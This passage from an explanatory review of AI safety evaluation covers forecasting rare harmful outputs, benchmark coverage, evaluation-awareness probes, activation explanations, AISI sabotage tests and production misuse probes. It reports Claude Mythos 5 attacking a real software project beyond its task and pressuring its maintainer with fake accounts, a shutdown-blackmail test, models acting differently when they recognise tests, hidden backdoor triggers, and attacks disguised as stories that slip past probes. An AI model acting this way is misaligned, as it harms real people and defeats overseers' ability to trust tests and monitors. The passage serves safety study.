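where C and k are constants fitted to the test data. Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks −log Q by the same factor. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that the top 1% of queries have a probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds, and the forecast continues the pattern:

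| Queries | −log₁₀ Q | Q | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 0.065 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest values in the test rather than to two points. They tried it on several Claude models from 2024, with up to 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a baseline that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time.

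The new method's advantage was larger when predicting the share of queries that pass a fixed danger threshold. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the baseline. The baseline also underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. For multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and self-preservation, where the queries were system prompts giving the model different roles, the new method's error was 1.05 orders of magnitude and the baseline's was 4.10.

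Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence or keyword, because it is quick to compute. In a smaller test that counted harmful answers in any wording, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest probability would pass 0.5.

These forecasts assume that the rare cases are more extreme versions of the common ones. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that triggers a hidden mechanism and makes the model always comply. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including the phrase. Without it, the forecast for 100,000 queries stays at 0.017, as in the table. But a set of 100,000 queries has an 86% chance of containing the phrase, in which case the highest probability is 1. The forecast can fail this way even when the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be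 too small to capture the extreme cases. They did not study what happens if the queries change, for example when attackers adapt to the model.

Hubinger and colleagues' code-writing models had a hidden trigger like the one in this example. Importance sampling looks for inputs that cause the behaviour instead of extending a trend, so it might find such a trigger, though this depends on where the search happens to lead.

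### Forecasts from general knowledge

Experts can also make predictions without looking inside a model. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested this on the harder question of how training a model towards one trait changes its other traits. They trained three models on 50 examples of each of 24 traits in turn, and measured the change in all the others, which they call spillover. The traits included cooperation, risk-taking, power-seeking and narcissism. One of their more worrying results was that training for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

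Claude Opus 5.5 read the definitions of the tests and forecast the spillover, without access to any results. Hunter and colleagues scored each forecast by its rank correlation with the measured changes, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering:

| Forecast based on | Rank correlation with measured spillover |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
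| Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| Reversing the direction (from B to A) | 0.18 |

The team gave Claude different theories to reason from, and the correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35. No theory was clearly better than letting Claude use its own judgement. Part of the shortfall was unavoidable, because Claude made the same forecast for all three models, whose results correlated with one another at only about 0.69.

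Asking the models about themselves did not help. When each predicted whether training on one trait would raise, lower or not change another, they were right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude. Haiku's account of its own arithmetic was similarly unreliable.

These correlations are not comparable with the AUROC scores of probes, because probes forecast what a fixed model will do on a prompt, not how training will change it. Within the table, the simple experiment of asking the model to adopt the trait and measuring what else changes gave a much better forecast than an advanced model's reasoning. However, showing the model eight examples of the trait in the prompt, instead of describing it, predicted the effects of training well in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B (0.67) but poorly in the version trained as a chatbot (0.16).

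## Whether test results carry over to real use

Jones and colleagues' forecasts assumed that future queries would resemble the test queries. Developers make a similar assumption whenever they use a test to decide whether to release a model, because they treat its behaviour on the test inputs as a sample of its behaviour with users. Suppose users send several kinds of request, where p(k) is the share of requests of kind k and r(k) is how often the model fails on them. Then

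failure rate in use = p(1)·r(1) + p(2)·r(2) + …

If a model fails on 1% of coding problems and 20% of legal questions, and 90% of requests are coding problems and 10% are legal questions, it fails on 2.9% of all requests. A test made only of coding problems would give an estimate of 1%. The legal questions activate parts of the model that the coding problems don't, like neuron B in the toy network, and adding legal questions to the test would correct the estimate.

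Adding questions to a test does not help if the model handles test questions differently from users' questions. Suppose it fails on 1% of coding problems that look like a test and 5% of those that come from a user. The test then measures an r(k) of about 1%, rather than the 5% that applies to users.

### Which concepts a benchmark activates

Software engineers have long measured how much of a program's code their tests run. In 2017, Pei and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks as neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. In the toy network, a single test at x = 3 activates A, B and C, giving full coverage. But its result, 1.016, doesn't show that the output climbs to about 2 and then falls. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that tests designed to raise neuron coverage detected fewer defects and used less natural inputs.

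In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) measured how well benchmarks cover "concepts", their term for the features of a sparse autoencoder, which have readable labels. For each concept, they average the activation over the tokens of each test question, add up these averages over the benchmark, and divide the total by the average total across all concepts. For example, if four concepts have totals of 6, 3, 1 and 0, the average is 2.5 and their coverage scores are 2.4, 1.2, 0.4 and 0. A concept counts as missing from a set of benchmarks if its average score across the set is almost zero.

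One study used an autoencoder with more than 45,000 concepts to check how well ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias covered the concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. There were 314 concepts that no benchmark covered, including "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". One of the ten most heavily covered concepts was about English Premier League football.

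Every benchmark except one missed at least 30% of the concepts. Many of these gaps are expected, because a mathematics test, for example, has no reason to cover most of the concepts. A language model judged between 4.9% and 34.5% of them relevant, depending on the benchmark. A gap is more informative when the missing concept belongs in the test. For example, a benchmark about social situations did not cover "Instructions about how someone should behave or what qualities to embody". In a separate analysis, compilation and computer security were among the least covered concepts in SWE-Bench, a popular test of fixing bugs in twelve real software projects, none of which is a compiler or a security tool.

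The coverage scores changed little when Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random fifth of the questions (standard deviation 0.025).

They also scored the model on each concept by averaging its scores on the questions, giving more weight to questions that activate the concept strongly. Llama did worst on concepts such as politely rejecting inappropriate requests. They warn that a low score could mean that the concept tends to appear in hard questions.

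Coverage scores are better at finding gaps than at showing that there are none. The method cannot detect gaps in anything the autoencoder has no concept for. It compares each concept with the benchmark's own average rather than with how often users' requests activate it, so a developer still has to judge which gaps matter. It also checks concepts one at a time, and 45,000 concepts form about a billion pairs. Benchmarks that cover two concepts separately could miss a failure that occurs only when both are active. An active concept may also have no effect on the answer, as Chen and colleagues found for highly active neurons.

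### Whether activations separate tests from real use

Good coverage doesn't help if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of evaluation awareness in six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt presented the other party as a real user and its partner presented it as an AI evaluator. For each layer, they averaged the difference between the residual streams at the last token:

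v = average of [h(real user) − h(evaluator)]

A new prompt's score is how far its own stream points along v, so low scores mean "like a test".

They then checked whether the score separated real chat messages from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models. Reporting only the best layer makes the signal look more consistent than it is. The AUROC was below chance in some layers of the Olmo models, and in Nemotron it reached about 0.8 in the earliest layers but stayed near chance after that.

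The models rarely wrote anything about being tested. Another language model graded 3,000 replies from each on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing strategy because of the test), and at least 93.9% of each model's replies got 0. Across individual prompts, the rank correlation between the probe's score and this grade never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. In four of the six models, scores from a random direction correlated with the grade at least as strongly. With so few grades above 0, any link would be hard to detect. Still, a tester cannot assume that the activations contain no sign of a test just because the reply doesn't mention one.

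Heidari and colleagues also followed the two Olmo models through training. The separation was present before the models learned to follow instructions and became clearer during the first stage of that training. The models presumably first learn what tests look like from ordinary text, so removing the signal entirely would be difficult.

### Recognising a test or recognising its format

A probe could separate benchmark questions from chat messages by format alone, because benchmark questions often have lettered options and stiff wording. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Devbunova in which probes trained on benchmark questions and chats mostly tracked the format. Devbunova then varied format and purpose separately, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. Probes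 trained on these prompts did pick up whether a prompt was a test or a real request.

Nayan and colleagues first asked 37 open models to judge whether conversations came from tests or real use, and 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. They then used 5,733 prompts that varied format and purpose separately, and the best model scored only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491. Both had mainly recognised the format. They scored above 0.9 on tests that looked like benchmarks and close to zero on real requests that looked like benchmarks.

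These figures describe the models' answers, but the activations can contain information that the answers don't use. In tests that concentrated on two small Gemma 3 models, probes still had an AUROC above 0.98 when the researchers rewrote prompts in ways that pushed the models' answers below chance. This weakens the objection but doesn't settle it, because a probe could also rely on another property that survives rewriting, such as the topic.

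Steering provides better evidence, because it tests what the direction does. Heidari and colleagues added a multiple of v to the residual stream while four of the models were writing. Steering towards the "evaluator" end raised the average grade for mentioning a test by 0.2 to 1.5 points on the 3-point scale. A direction that represented only lettered options and stiff wording would be unlikely to do that. Nayan and colleagues also found that steering changed results on three tasks, while random directions did not.

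But v came from prompts that mention an evaluator, so it may represent the general idea of evaluation. Amplifying it strongly could then make a model write about tests whatever its situation. Strong amplification also damaged the output, and sometimes made Qwen3-32B return empty replies. The experiments show that amplifying v affects what models write, but they are weaker evidence that v affects behaviour at its natural strength.

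Nayan and colleagues measured effects on behaviour more directly by giving 35 models 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. The first result fits the worry that models behave better when watched, but given the second, the models did not simply behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Either phrase may have made them more cautious. In one model, Qwen2 7B, calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30.1 percentage points.

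The results also depended on how the replies were scored. Using a language model to judge them gave 21 significant effects out of 140 combinations of model and framing, while searching for refusal phrases gave one.

How well models detected tests, how much they changed their behaviour and how they responded to steering were also mostly unrelated. Only one of the 15 correlations between the study's measures was significant. A model that scores high on spotting tests may therefore behave no differently during them, and a low score is little reassurance that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use.

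### Unspoken recognition in Claude Opus 4.6

A probe can look only for something that a researcher has already thought of. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead trained a copy of the model to turn an activation vector into a few paragraphs of text. A second copy, which sees only the text, tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt vector close to the original:

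error = average of |h − rebuilt h|²

In the final versions, the rebuilt vectors accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, so the text must contain much of the information in the vector. This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, but paraphrasing it or translating it into French made the rebuilt vectors only slightly worse, so there is little sign of a hidden code.

The explanations can still be false. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about a text's general subject were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable than claims that appeared only once. Researchers can check these claims against the passage, but they have no equivalent check for claims about what the model was "thinking".

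Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, before its release. One safety test gives the model evidence that an engineer plans to shut it down, along with information it could use to blackmail the engineer. In one run, the model did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But the method's explanation of its activations included the line "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

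Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) estimated how often a model recognises that it is being tested. It took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, generated an explanation of the activations at each, and had a language model check whether any explanation referred to a test. By this measure, the model recognised a test in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, it never mentioned a test in its written output. The rate was 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% for real conversations on the Claude website.

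The method flags a transcript if the grader flags any of its 50 explanations, so rare errors add up. A grader that wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Comparing groups is therefore more informative than any single percentage. For SWE-bench, the closest comparison is with real coding sessions, where the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

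The measure can also miss cases. On the blackmail test, it showed less recognition than the model's written output did, apparently because 50 tokens from a reply of several thousand rarely included the part that mentioned the test. Even the explanations for tokens right beside that part did not mention the test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the measure by changing how likely the model should be to recognise a test. Steering the model towards "this is a test" raised the figure in all six evaluations, and steering it away lowered the figure. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, an exam question about a chemical spectrum became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The figure fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

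This is good evidence that the explanations track something related to recognising a test. The implications for the test results are less clear. Some of the flagged explanations for SWE-bench only named the benchmark, and a model may solve a coding problem the same way whether or not it recognises the source. Recognition is a bigger concern in the blackmail test, because refusing is the obvious choice for a model that recognises the scenario as a test.

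### Making tests harder to recognise

One response is to make the tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. In these tests, another language model plays the user and invents the results of the assistant's actions. This often looks fake, so the team copied the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

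They then showed the models pairs of transcripts, one from AISI staff's real use of Claude Code and one from a simulation of similar tasks, and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance. But when the simulations contained the sabotage scenarios, all the models they compared rated the simulations as more test-like than the real sessions.

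The simulated environment was the same, so the difference between these results comes from the task. Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be valid when the task leads the model to recognise that it is being tested. If a real user asked for the same suspicious-looking work, the model would probably react in the same way, so the test would still predict its behaviour. The prediction fails when the cue exists only in the simulation, such as an implausible tool result.

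The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. A language model grader flagged some transcripts, but every one they checked was a false alarm. Two Anthropic models often mentioned that they might be in a test. When they could reason before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. These figures count only written mentions. In Opus 4.6, explanations of the activations suggested that the model recognised several tests without writing about it, so the lower figure for Opus 4.5 may not mean that it recognised tests less often than Sonnet 4.5.

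Souly and colleagues also note that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of not being caught, or when some other trigger appeared. A realistic simulation reduces the chance of missing the first kind of sabotage, but a test can reveal the second kind only if it contains the trigger.

### What a model says and what it does

In July 2026, a model made the opposite mistake in an AISI test and treated real people as part of the test. AISI had given several models a simulated network to break into. The institute deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the task, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model called the people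 involved "personas". AISI said at the time that it was not yet sure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in which the model submitted malicious code, starting just before the submission. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, each suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet connection was real. They then either let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was allowed.

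After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would cause harm and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. With an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs started from a particular point, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The AISI replays suggest that the problem extends beyond Mythos 5. Of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, six often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers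 and actions was clear in three of them.

Mythos 5 would therefore have scored well on a questionnaire about the ethics of the attack, but the score would have been a poor guide to its conduct. The same summary led to different judgements depending on whether the next input was a question or a continuing task. The earlier example about bananas, where a model judged two related statements by different mechanisms, suggests one way this could happen. AISI's related explanation is that training meant to make the model behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. AISI did not test this, and the replays compared the models' outputs, not their activations.

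The models' written reasoning did not always help explain the attacks. The share of attack runs with any explicit reasoning about harm to real people ranged from 11% to 57% across models. Mythos 5 often gave invalid arguments for continuing. For example, it noticed a file of instructions for an AI coding tool in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

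This bias makes ordinary test results harder to interpret. A model that behaves badly in a test and writes that it is in a simulation might behave the same way in reality, since Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation when the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting such behaviour as evidence of a problem, rather than excusing it on the assumption that the model would act differently in reality.

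Claude Opus 5.5, the seventh model, never attacked in these replays, but its reasoning more often raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested. This suspicion, which might not arise with a real target, may partly explain why it behaved better than earlier Claude models. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulations too often for them to trust its results.

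All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity tasks. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* notes that it is unclear whether the same reasoning would appear elsewhere, and that AISI says written reasoning alone cannot establish what drove the model's actions.

### Monitoring real use with probes

Developers who can't fully trust tests can also monitor the model in use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They estimate that running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having another language model read every request, because Gemini has already computed the activations. Google DeepMind has since used similar probes in its public Gemini products.

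Developers train and check a monitor on examples and assume, as with any other test, that it will work on users' requests. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on prompts of ordinary length and then tried them on very long ones, where the request sat among whole repositories of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

A simple linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0, a harmful request takes up 100 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 4.5, so the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request leaves the average at about −0.999, so the probe raises no alarm.

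The team's preferred design calculates a weighted average within every window of 10 neighbouring tokens and uses the highest result. In the example, some window contains only harmful tokens, so the score stays at 10 however long the prompt is. The table shows how often each monitor got it wrong:

| Monitor | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, attacks rewritten as stories | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
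|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learned weighting) | 9.98% | 87.88% | 43.39% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Preferred probe (10-token windows) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The linear probe would have looked adequate in a test on short prompts, but it missed nearly all the long attacks. Its developers could correct this because they knew that prompts would get longer and understood why averaging failed. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, cutting its miss rate on them to 1.34%, but the training took 22 times the resources.

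Judging a prompt by its highest-scoring token can cause more false alarms on longer prompts, because they contain more places where an innocent passage can score highly. One design that did this raised false alarms on 43.97% of ordinary long prompts. The preferred design avoids most of this problem by requiring several neighbouring tokens to score highly together.

Rewritten attacks were harder to handle than longer inputs. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised each attack as part of a story, the preferred probe missed 42.46% of the attacks, hardly better than the linear probe. A language model reading the text missed about half as many. Kramár and colleagues suggest having the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on about 8% of requests gave a lower estimated error than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide.

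When the target is rare, most alarms are false, as with Huang and colleagues' forecasts of wrong answers. At the rates in the table, if 100 of every million short requests are attacks, the preferred probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only about 1 alarm in 78 would be real. A developer therefore needs a more careful second check before refusing a request or suspending a user.

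### Flagging unusual activations

These probes look for one known kind of misuse. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that monitors built this way can miss risks that people have no category for. Anomaly detection instead learns what ordinary activations look like and flags anything far from them, so it doesn't need a definition of harm. In the toy network, a detector built from tests between 1 and 2 would flag x = 3 because B is far more active there than in any of the tests.

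A standard measure adds up how unusual each of the vector's numbers is:

d² = ((h₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((h₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + …

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each number on ordinary inputs. The full version, the Mahalanobis distance, also allows for correlations between the numbers. The measure works well with a few numbers but can miss a single large change among thousands. If the 3,072 numbers in Llama 3.2 3B's residual stream varied independently along bell curves, d² would average 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. One number 10 standard deviations from its mean would add only about 100. A detector set to flag 1% of ordinary inputs would catch this change only about 15% of the time.

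A detector could instead check each feature separately, but then false alarms add up. Suppose it monitors 45,000 features and each has a one in 100,000 chance of raising a false alarm on an ordinary request. If the errors are independent, about 36% of ordinary requests would set off at least one alarm.

Unusual activations are also an unreliable sign of trouble. Adler and colleagues found that GPT-2's attention on random text deviated from the average without improving its predictions. Conversely, a harmful request may produce activations that look normal. Kramár and colleagues point out that requests for help with cyberattacks closely resemble legitimate security work, which is common among Gemini's users. An anomaly detector would therefore be most useful against something like Hubinger and colleagues' hidden trigger, and only if the trigger changes the activations enough to stand out from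 ordinary variation between requests.
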